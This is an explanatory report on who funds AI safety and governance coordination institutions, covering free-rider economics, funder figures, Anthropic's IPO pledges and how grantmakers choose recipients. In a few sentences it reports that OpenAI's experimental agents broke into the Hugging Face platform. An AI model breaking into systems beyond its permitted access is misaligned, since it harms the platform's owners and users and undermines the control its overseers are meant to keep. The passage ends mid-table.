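# Philanthropic funding for AI safety and governance: who pays for coordination institutions and how they are built

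## What is a coordination institution, and why would a donor pay for one?

A coordination institution is an organisation that mainly helps parties with separate interests share information, agree on facts or rules, or act together. The parties here are companies, universities and governments with a stake in artificial intelligence. Their common concerns are AI safety and AI governance, which overlap. AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. AI governance covers the rules, institutions and practices that direct how people develop and use AI. Private donors pay for much of the independent work on both. Some of that money goes to organisations that examine frontier AI companies, the firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic that develop the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

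### What these institutions do

Most coordination institutions do one or more of four jobs. One is convening, which means getting people to talk who otherwise would not. Palfrey (2025), in *Future Problem-Solving*, points to the "Track II" dialogues on nuclear weapons, where people outside government trade information when their governments are not officially talking. The AI counterpart is a conference in Singapore where scientists from several countries wrote *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list of the research they think is most needed.

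Assessing evidence means reading the research and reporting what it supports. The Singapore scientists built on one such assessment, the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and 33 governments backed it.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces testing and inspection to 1865, when a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed someone. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV system that now certifies cars and medical devices. METR and Apollo Research, two small groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities, do comparable work today.

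The remaining job is pooling money from several funders for research they can all use. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that rival AI companies should do some of their safety research jointly, because competition otherwise pushes each to skimp on it.

Other jobs can't be done with private money alone. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts proposals for new international bodies into seven models, one of which is enforcing standards or restrictions. A donor can pay someone to design an enforcement agency, but only governments can give it powers.

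### How donors hold and give their money

US law divides charities into private foundations and public charities. A private foundation gets its money mainly from one person, family or company, while a public charity usually draws on many donors or on government. The IRS guidance page *EO operational requirements* explains that foundations face stricter rules because they are less open to public scrutiny. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, called the sponsor. The donor gives the money irrevocably and then recommends grants, but the sponsor owns the account and formally makes the grants. Leff (2025) puts the total in such accounts at $326 billion in 2023.

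Donors can also share the work of choosing grants in two other ways. In a pooled fund, one team makes grants with money from several donors. A donor adviser recommends grants to wealthy donors, who still make the final decision.

Forbes India reports that Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, hold about $10 billion in a private foundation, Good Ventures, and additional money in donor-advised funds. An adviser, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), recommends almost all of their grants. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre on philanthropy, that they built the adviser outside their foundation so that other donors could use it too. Coefficient Giving has since started pooled funds with other billionaires' money.

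Grants differ in how much they restrict the recipient. An organisation may spend general support on any of its charitable work, but it must spend a project grant on one task. A seed grant pays to start an organisation that has no track record yet.

### The free-rider problem

The free-rider problem is the usual explanation for why companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would need a donor to pay for a coordination institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that produce it: what each member of a group gains depends mainly on what the others contribute; each member loses more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution; and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. Everyone then has a reason to wait for somebody else to contribute.

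In an example with invented figures, four frontier AI companies could share a testing body that costs $15 million a year. The body is worth $6 million a year to each company, because common tests save it work and because a disaster at one firm would hurt all four. Together they would gain $24 million by spending $15 million, but no company would pay alone, since it would spend $15 million to get $6 million.

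| Who pays | Cost to each paying company | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $15m | −$9m | +$6m |
| Three companies, equally | $5m | +$1m | +$6m |
| Four companies, equally | $3.75m | +$2.25m | no non-payers |
| Donor $10m, one company the rest | $5m | +$1m | +$6m |
| Donor $10m, four companies the rest | $1.25m | +$4.75m | no non-payers |

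An equal split leaves every company better off. But a company that stays out while the other three pay does better still, because it gets the $6 million benefit for free. Only one company can do this. If two stay out, the other two must each pay $7.5 million for something worth $6 million to them, and the body closes. Each company therefore wants to be the one that doesn't pay, and while all four hold out, nobody founds the body and nobody benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this outcome "non-production".

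Now a donor puts in $10 million. Any one company would gain $1 million by paying the remaining $5 million, so the body can exist. The companies are in something like a game of chicken, in which each would rather pay than lose the body but would much rather a rival paid. Another obstacle is what the Encyclopedia calls the "sucker effect": people refuse to contribute because they hate being exploited, even when they would gain by contributing. A $1 million gain may not outweigh that. A company that does pay becomes the only industry payer, covering a third of the budget of a body that tests its three competitors.

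The donor could instead offer the $10 million only if all four companies contribute $1.25 million each. The body would then fail if any company refused, so no company could benefit from it without paying. But the companies must believe the donor would withdraw the offer, and a donor who thinks the testing is urgent might fund the body anyway.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds a "classic free-rider problem" among AI developers. One careless firm could devastate the whole industry, yet each firm has an incentive to cut corners and leave its competitors with most of the consequences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that firms that agree on a safety measure may still be unable to commit to it credibly. Both arguments are based on incentives, and the real value of a shared tester could be far above or below $6 million. For a company that expected to do badly in the tests,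 the value might be negative.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) acknowledges that the companies spend heavily on their own safety research. Work that benefits more than the firm paying for it tends to be underfunded. The paper's example is modelling accidents that would hit many insured firms at once, which everyone could use but no single firm has enough reason to fund.

The $24 million also leaves out everyone who is not an AI company. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many of the potential harms fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to pay for preventing them. Four companies could split the bill perfectly and still buy less testing than the public would want. This is probably the better reason for a donor to pay, because it would hold even if the companies stopped free-riding.

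A donor is not always necessary. The boiler owners of 1865 managed without one, though it took an explosion to get them started. The insurance may have helped. The economist Mancur Olson argued that groups can overcome free riding by tying a private benefit to membership, and boiler insurance is such a benefit.

### Three senses of "neutral"

An institution is neutral if none of the parties it brings together controls it or sees it as acting for any one of them. People use the word to refer to where an institution's money comes from, who controls its decisions, or whether rivals trust it. An institution can be neutral in one of these senses but not the others.

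In 1997, the media owner Ted Turner pledged $1 billion to United Nations causes. All the money came from him, but UN officials govern how it is used, through a fund whose advisory board the Deputy Secretary-General chairs (Harris and Deb, 2024, *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*).

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate after its experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood depends on philanthropy, including a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Although donors funded Redwood, OpenAI chose the investigators and gave them access.

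Public trust is harder to secure, because no grant agreement or bylaw can supply it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) maps the ties between AI companies, their wealthy investors, the charities those investors fund and the testing groups the charities support. He then applies the test METR uses for conflicts of interest among its staff, which asks whether a sensible outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust" in METR's findings. He suggests imagining oil companies in place of the AI firms. The map contains no case of a tester softening a finding, but Bak-Coleman's complaint does not depend on one, since it concerns whether the public can be expected to trust the arrangement at all.

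Some opponents go much further. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a partisan student paper, presents the METR and Redwood report as one step in a premeditated campaign by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Shared donors and former employers are weak evidence of a plot, but they evidently lead some readers to dismiss a body even though its money came from outside the company under investigation.

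Belief can also last after the other two are gone. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Investors kept relying on its audits until Enron collapsed.

### The case for donors going first

If the company being tested pays the testing body, Andersen's problem returns. Government is the obvious alternative, but Harris and Deb explain why it is slow to act. Technology can develop faster than governments can regulate it, which they call the "pacing problem." The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, but some provisions were to take effect up to three years later. Companies can also threaten to leave a jurisdiction, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman did in Europe before he backed down. And most countries hesitate to restrain themselves before they know that others will follow.

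Harris and Deb warned that a later president could easily reverse the White House's 2023 executive order on AI. By 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports, the order's requirement that developers share safety details with the government was gone. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a White House document containing voluntary promises, including one to work with an independent evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) read it as a signal that no regulation was coming for now. The document also did not settle who would fund the evaluators, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) observed.

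Donors can move in the meantime because wealthy people and foundations can commit money quickly and with more tolerance for failure than a government has. A donor can write off a failed grant, but a minister who backed the same institution would have to explain the loss to a parliament. Harris and Deb, following earlier writers, call this philanthropic money society's "risk capital." They propose using it to fund an interim international AI institution, and they cite a smaller precedent in which foundations helped fund the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. That support meant the body, made up of 38 experts from every region of the world, did not have to wait for contributions from member states.

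Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, stresses endurance over speed. He wants philanthropy to supply "patient capital" for goals that neither the state nor the market is meeting, and much of the work on AI fits that description. Tuna told Forbes India that to manage the risks of AI "you need coordination across companies and across countries". Ministries have no authority over other countries' companies, nor do companies over their rivals, so no one is naturally responsible for this coordination or has a budget for it.

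The Hugging Face investigation is the best recent evidence for funding early. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient helped Redwood get started. The large grant dates from November 2025, and outside analysts already existed when OpenAI needed them the following summer.

This case comes largely from people in philanthropy. Tuna chairs Coefficient, Palfrey runs a foundation, and Deb was a managing director at Omidyar Network, another philanthropic organisation, when he wrote the paper with Harris. They are still fairly candid about philanthropy's dangers. Harris and Deb call philanthropic wealth "never apolitical" and want checks on the power of anyone who funds their institution, and Palfrey concedes that the list of bad philanthropic practices is long.

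Donors also lack the power to punish free riders, which states have long used. A donor can make cooperation easier and invite companies to take part, but cannot compel them, so a company can accept on its own terms. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The programme OpenAI announced in November was narrower, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research, one of four organisations taking part, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety group, said that none of the assessors could see the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships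 over time.

Donor funding can also stop. Much of the next wave of giving depends on shares in AI companies, and TNW concludes that a fall in their value would shrink the budget for examining AI just as the case for examining it grew stronger. In the worked example, a donor who leaves takes $10 million out of a $15 million budget. The only company contributing, which had been paying $5 million, would then have to pay the full $15 million for something worth $6 million to it.

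## Who pays for AI safety and governance work in 2026?

About 70% of the 2025 funding on the main public list of AI safety donors went through Coefficient Giving, the adviser to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a website where donors pay for AI safety projects, so it appears on its own list. Its staff call many of the numbers best guesses and say that they count some money twice. For example, Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes grants to individuals, so the same dollar can appear in both rows.

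### The main funders

The table covers eight of the thirteen funders on the list. Reported figures come from the funder or a public page about it, and cover money already awarded or recommended. Targeted figures are what the funder says it aims or expects to give. Manifund inferred the estimated figures or heard them privately.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
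| Coefficient Giving | $409m (reported) | over $1bn (targeted) | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz (Facebook) |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 (reported) | $250m (estimated) | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m (reported) | $200m (targeted) | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m (reported) | up to $100m (targeted) | Not given in the bulletin |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | about $100m (targeted) | More than a dozen donors, none from major AI companies |
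| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m (reported) | $64m (reported) | Jaan Tallinn (Skype), joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m (estimated) | $40m (estimated) | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m (reported) | $20m (estimated) | Eric and Wendy Schmidt (Google) |

The other five are smaller or newer. Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026, expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. BlueDot, Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund and the German investor Jan Beckers's GTR AI Safety Fund should together give about $33 million this year.

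Each row lists who makes or recommends the grants, often not the person who provides the money. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million, so some of Moskovitz's Facebook fortune reaches the field without passing through Coefficient.

The 2026 figures are less certain than the 2025 ones. Longview published its $200 million target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for everything it funds, including animal welfare. Manifund lists $40 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund based on private communications, but the estimate in its own grants database is $25 million. Schmidt Sciences closed three calls for AI safety proposals during the year and had announced no winners by 1 November. Announced money sometimes never arrives. The Navigation Fund, the foundation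 of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but it seems not to have done so, and the statement is no longer on its website.

None of the rows separates money for coordination institutions from money for laboratory research or training, but some funders describe coordination work. Astralis funds international cooperation in Asia, including China, and its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million to whoever gets frontier AI companies to inspect one another's security under independent supervision. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is eight times the maximum prize. It is for Resolution, a new organisation that does alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people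 intend).

### Why Coefficient's figures differ

The published figures for Coefficient's 2025 giving are $351 million, $409 million and over $1 billion. All three can be right because they cover different things.

The lowest figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post. It reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and forecasts over $1 billion for 2026. These sums cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people to work on the problem). The post doesn't list policy among these categories, but Coefficient has an AI policy team in Washington, so the figures may exclude some governance funding.

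Manifund reached its $409 million figure by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists for 2025, one for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund (189 grants worth $324.3 million) and one for a general global catastrophic risks fund (43 grants worth $85.0 million). The sum may be too high because the second fund also supports work outside AI, but it may also be too low because the public lists are incomplete. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to three kinds of AI work, which is more than the AI fund's entire list. The lists also keep changing. The second fund's 2025 total fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in the two weeks to 1 October 2026, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants.

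Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025 to all its causes, including global health and farm animals. A forecast of the same size for 2026 covers AI alone. Smith reported in September that Coefficient was on track to give about $2 billion to all causes in 2026, so AI has grown from about a third of its giving to about half.

The AI figures are also commitments, which can take years to pay out. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three. If Coefficient Giving counts such grants in the year it approves them, as the word "committed" suggests, the total for 2026 includes money that the recipients will spend in 2027 or later. Much of the 2026 total came in August, when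 Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

### Coefficient's share of the total

The thirteen rows total $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, even though its giving more than doubles.

The fall in Coefficient's share is less certain than it looks. The total for the other twelve funders rises from $157 million in 2025 to $852 million in 2026, but $650 million of the 2026 figure consists of targets or estimates for four funders: the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis. If those four gave half the listed amounts, Coefficient's share would be 65%. The 2025 total also has no entry for Astralis or the GTR fund, although GTR's parent foundation has made grants since 2023. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million for 2025, instead of $409 million, lowers its share for that year to 69%.

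The figures support the claim that Coefficient directs more than half of the listed money in both years. They don't show how quickly the field is diversifying, and the list gives no separate total for governance that could be used to calculate a share. According to Berger, donors other than Good Ventures, one couple's foundation, supplied over $200 million of what Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025, so Coefficient's share doesn't measure that couple's money alone.

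A new institution that doesn't want to depend on Coefficient has more potential funders than it did a year ago, but several are hard to approach. Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests, Schmidt Sciences has no AI safety call open, and Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large numbers. The Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", with more to come. Manifund estimated the year's total from that statement. By 1 November the Foundation had not published a list of those grants. The programme is also broader than what most of the other funders would call AI safety. It covers the safety of AI models and defences against biological and cyber attacks, but also the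 effects of AI on young people.

The OpenAI Foundation's website lists AI resilience as one of three priorities, alongside life sciences and civil society. The foundation's announcements in September 2026 included ones on public health data, voice technology and forecasting for small farmers.

By late September the Foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million across all its programmes, according to an Inside Philanthropy count that Manifund cites. It had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. The Foundation counts approved agreements toward its goal of investing $1 billion within a year, so it could meet the goal with much of the money still unpaid.

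### Donors concerned with democracy, work and rights

Another group of donors worries mainly about who gains and who loses from AI systems already in use. In November 2023, ten foundations said they were together contributing more than $200 million to reduce harms from AI and promote its responsible use. The Ford Foundation announced the initiative in response to Vice President Kamala Harris, who had named five areas of need that day. The foundations adopted her list: protecting democracy and rights, using AI in the public interest, helping workers, making AI models and companies more transparent and accountable, and developing international rules.

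A larger initiative, Humanity AI, launched on 14 October 2025 with $500 million over five years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). Like the 2023 group, it has ten founding members. Six were in that group (Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla and Omidyar Network), and Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and Siegel are new. The two sums can't safely be added because the membership overlaps and the 2023 announcement described work already under way.

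Each foundation in Humanity AI makes its own grants in one or more of the shared areas, as the MacArthur Foundation explains, while Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund. The announcement doesn't give the pool's share of the $500 million. The coalition's priorities are democracy, education, culture, labour and security. It planned to support groups including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which defends the right to data privacy, according to EPIC's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* (2025).

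The Hewlett Foundation, which belongs to neither coalition, has made exploratory grants on AI.

| | Safety funders on Manifund's list | 2023 coalition | Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $566m in 2025; $1.85bn expected in 2026 | over $200m, no period given | $500m over five years |
| Main concern | Severe harm from advanced AI | Democracy, rights, workers | Democracy, education, culture, work, security |
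| International rules | Some funders | A named priority | Not a named priority |
| Checking AI models | Yes | A named priority | Partly, under security |

Humanity AI averages $100 million a year, and Coefficient committed more than three times that to AI safety in August 2026. Anyone founding a coordination institution who looked only at these sums would go to the safety funders first.

The change in priorities between the two coalitions supports the same conclusion. In 2023 the foundations listed international rules and the transparency of AI models as priorities, the two areas closest to a coordination institution's work. Neither is a heading in Humanity AI. Its security priority comes closest, calling for companies to be held to "the highest standards", but its examples are driverless cars and automated credit decisions. An institution that tests frontier models could probably make a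 case for funding under that heading, but it would compete with groups that work on lending or car safety.

The groups overlap more than their member lists suggest. None of Humanity AI's ten founders appears in Manifund's bulletin, but Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said at the launch that the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies", and many safety funders would agree. Money made in AI is also going to subjects that the older foundations fund. The OpenAI Foundation is developing a programme on AI's economic effects, and Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying them, twice Humanity AI's yearly average for all its priorities.

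The largest donors to work on AI's dangers are now a co-founder of Facebook and his wife. They depart from the pattern that ABC News' *Foundations seek to advance AI for good* found in August 2023, when technology billionaires tended to back AI's benefits and foundations without technology money focused more on its dangers. The Schmidts still fit that pattern fairly well. They have put $125 million into AI research and $148 million into a programme for young scientists who use AI, compared with $10 million for AI safety in 2025.

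### The money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own figure, roughly 20% of its shares are intended for the "public good". The charitable money would come by four routes.

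| Route | Value on paper | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, 5% of shares | about $80bn at $95 a share | Anthropic's fund must choose recipients and pay them |
| Seven founders' pledges, 80% of their equity | $112bn at the $83 listing price | Each founder must give the shares away |
| Employees' pledges | about $23bn (estimated) | Employees must carry out their pledges, most of them after spring 2027 |
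| Company matching | about $53bn (estimated) | An employee must give first |

The figures for the fund, the employees and the match come from TechCrunch, as relayed by UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The founders' figure can be checked against Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which lists each founder's holding from the amended prospectus. Together they hold about 1.7 billion shares. Four-fifths of those shares, the portion pledged, would be worth $113 billion at $83 a share, close to the reported sum, and $129 billion at $95. A $12 change in the share price therefore changes the founders' promised giving by about $16 billion, nearly nine times the total Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026.

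The Public Benefit Fund already holds almost 850 million Anthropic shares. But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, according to Sultan and Shah in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, so Anthropic still controls the shares. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by 50%, which would first happen at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political contributions. When it announced the fund in October, it had not yet said how the fund would be run.

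The founders' promise is less binding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) takes its headline from a quoted description of it. Founders can change their minds, and even those who don't will have less to give if the share price falls.

Anthropic matches its employees' share donations, adding up to three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one share for each donated by newer staff. On the best terms, a gift of 1,000 shares worth $83,000 at the listing price would become $332,000. About half of the workforce takes part. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that pledging also gives employees some power inside the company, because they hold a special class of shares whose votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged.

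Pledged shares still belong to the person who promised them, and according to KSL's report, many employees can neither sell nor donate most of their stock until spring 2027. Even after the shares are transferred, someone must make a grant before a charity can spend the money. Many employees may give to donor-advised funds, where the shares or the proceeds can sit for years.

Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, indicates that the company had transferred far fewer shares than it had reserved to match pledges. It had reserved more than 550 million for pledges made before 30 September, UA.News reports. In October, it handed over about 28 million shares, worth $2 billion, to match the stock that employees donated in August, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. Those shares have no vote while a charity holds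 them, but they become ordinary shares when sold.

Much less is publicly known to have reached the third stage. The company has committed $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and it gave the city of San Francisco $50 million from outside the fund. Employees may have recommended many grants from their own accounts, but nobody has published a total.

No one has promised most of this money to AI safety either. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that organisations linked to effective altruism and AI safety research will benefit considerably. The Associated Press found charities for the global poor and for wild animals preparing for the same donors, and at least one founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children. Some of the older money is also linked to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company early, though a spokesperson told the New York Times that he and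 Tuna had moved the stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it.

### The projections of $37 billion to $40 billion a year

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, made the most widely quoted forecast of how much AI wealth will go to charity. In a May 2026 blog post, she estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spend 10% of that each year, charities would get $37 billion annually. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rounded this to "$40-ish billion" when he spoke to Smith, and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations. He said it would still be less than a tenth of all US giving.

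Anthropic's listing has settled only part of this. The estimate also depends on OpenAI listing at something like the value Ransohoff assumed, on both share prices holding up for years while people sell, and on the founders and employees doing what they have said they will do. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he thinks the sense of danger around AI may make this generation hurry.

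The spending rate matters as much as the assets. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year. At that rate, the same $370 billion would yield $18.5 billion a year, half the forecast, even if all the donors kept their promises.

A small part of either sum would transform AI safety. Five percent of the $37 billion would equal everything that Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. It is unclear whether the field could spend that much well. Coefficient Giving, which has about 75 full-time staff on AI by Manifund's estimate, already says that staff time is its main constraint.

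## How do funders decide what to start and how much to give?

Coefficient Giving seeks out most of the organisations it funds, which takes more of its scarce staff time than reading applications would. Some other funders hire temporary judges or give trusted individuals their own budgets. The choice of method affects which institutions get started.

### A grant at Coefficient Giving

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a grant usually starts when a staff investigator hears of a promising person or organisation and arranges a conversation. If the investigator wants to continue, senior colleagues read a short write-up and raise the questions they want answered. The investigator then looks into the plan, its possible problems and what the applicant would do with a smaller or larger sum. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time.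 Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months.

The investigator then writes up the full case for approval, which often takes another week or two. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it had shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator.

Coefficient then recommends the grant to a funding partner, such as Good Ventures, which checks that the grant is legal and makes the formal decision. Over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient had conditionally approved were paid, and in most of the exceptions the recipient had asked to cancel or postpone. In practice, two people at Coefficient can decide whether a typical grant is a good idea, and the later checks mostly concern law and paperwork. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for a US nonprofit, 40 for a nonprofit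 elsewhere and 76 for a university outside the US.

Some of the money is general support. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact got $25.6 million in general support over three years. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered both general support and project grants, typically $200,000 to $2 million a year. General support suits a new coordination institution, which has to pay staff and rent before any company has agreed to take part in a project. But with a restricted grant, the donor can more easily see what the money bought.

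Coefficient doesn't ask for written reports by default. The investigator commonly checks in every six months and investigates again when a renewable grant is about to end. If Coefficient doesn't renew a grant, it may give the organisation one final year of funding at the same annual rate, according to a guide for farm animal grantees that it published under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The guide doesn't guarantee this final year, and the AI teams may handle it differently.

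### Two fast grants

Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The investigation and approval would normally have taken at least five weeks.

Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and then took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to The Logic. His institute, MAISI, plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with developers of the most advanced models. Coefficient could quickly establish that other mathematicians would probably talk to him, since the medal is good evidence of that, but the medal is no evidence that he can run an institute. His job at OpenAI gives him contacts that the visitors will want, but if the institute ever assessed OpenAI's work, rival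 companies could fairly doubt its neutrality.

Resolution, an alignment research organisation, got sixteen times as much. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to the confirmed grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the money into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". (Compute is the processing power needed to run AI models.) The nonprofit was founded in June 2026 and announced the grant in early July, as Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported.

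Resolution's founders were already well known in the field. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. His alignment team at the institute ran a pooled research fund of about £27 million. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch.

The condition means Coefficient won't pay for researchers Resolution never hires. But it doesn't protect Coefficient if the research fails, and it gives Resolution a reason to grow even if a smaller team would do better work. Resolution's announcement doesn't give the hiring targets, but it mentions a small budget for grants to other researchers, so Resolution, though new, will also be a funder.

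### Looking for founders

Coefficient sometimes has a project in mind before it has anyone to run it. A member of its AI staff describes how this works in a May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Staff look for something important that nobody is doing, persuade a suitable person to found an organisation to do it, and help the founder start quickly. The post's wish list includes a credible scorecard of AI companies, technology for verifying agreements and more independent auditors. Several of these would be coordination institutions or tools for them. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for this work.

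Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which began in September 2026, extends the search to the public by recruiting talent scouts, holding pitch days with other organisations and paying a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. According to Manifund, a project can get $200,000 to $2 million at the "pre-seed" stage, $2 million to $20 million at the "seed" stage and $20 million to over $200 million for growth. A founder could therefore build a very large institution from the start with Coefficient as the only funder.

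Coefficient particularly wants founders who now work at frontier AI companies. They know how the companies operate, which would help with inspecting one. Some may also keep shares in their former employer, so if they test it, they gain financially if it does well.

Incubators do similar work on a smaller scale. Halcyon Futures offers up to $500,000 to people changing careers and up to $3 million to start a nonprofit, and it also invests in companies. It says it has helped start 30 organisations and companies, which have since raised $500 million. That sum shows that other funders liked these organisations, but not how many would have started without Halcyon or whether they have made AI safer. BlueDot runs a five-day programme for founders and offers up to $200,000 to those it backs.

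A weakness of this approach is that funders can only fill gaps they have noticed. EA Funds, which runs pooled funds for donors linked to effective altruism, makes this argument for its new Transformative AI Fund. The fund takes applications from anyone and expects some of its best grants to go to projects it would never have thought to request. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, and EA Funds says a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. EA Funds was raising money when it wrote this, but its point about small grants is plausible, and Tailwind's smallest grant is eight times that $25,000.

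### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a panel of part-time judges, called recommenders, and an algorithm called the S-process (the "S" stands for simulation).

Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant to show how much good the next dollar would do. The curve falls as the applicant receives more, because an organisation should spend its first money on what matters most. The recommenders discuss the applicants and adjust their curves. The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender to show how much the funder values letting that recommender direct the next dollar. The software then allocates the money in small steps, each time to the use where the next dollar has the highest value.

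In a simplified example with invented numbers, a funder has $900,000 to give in steps of $100,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. The funder trusts Ana more, so she directs two steps for each one that Ben directs. The applicants are a body that tests AI models, a dialogue between scientists from rival countries and a training programme. The table shows how much each recommender values each successive $100,000 that an applicant receives, whoever directs it.

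| Recommender | Applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Testing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana | Dialogue | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana | Training | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | Testing | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | Dialogue | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | Training | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Ana puts her first two steps into testing, which she values at 10 and then 8. Ben puts his into training, which he values at 9. On Ana's next turn, she values more testing at only 6 and the first $100,000 for the dialogue at 7, so she switches to the dialogue.

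| Step | Directed by | Goes to | Value to that recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
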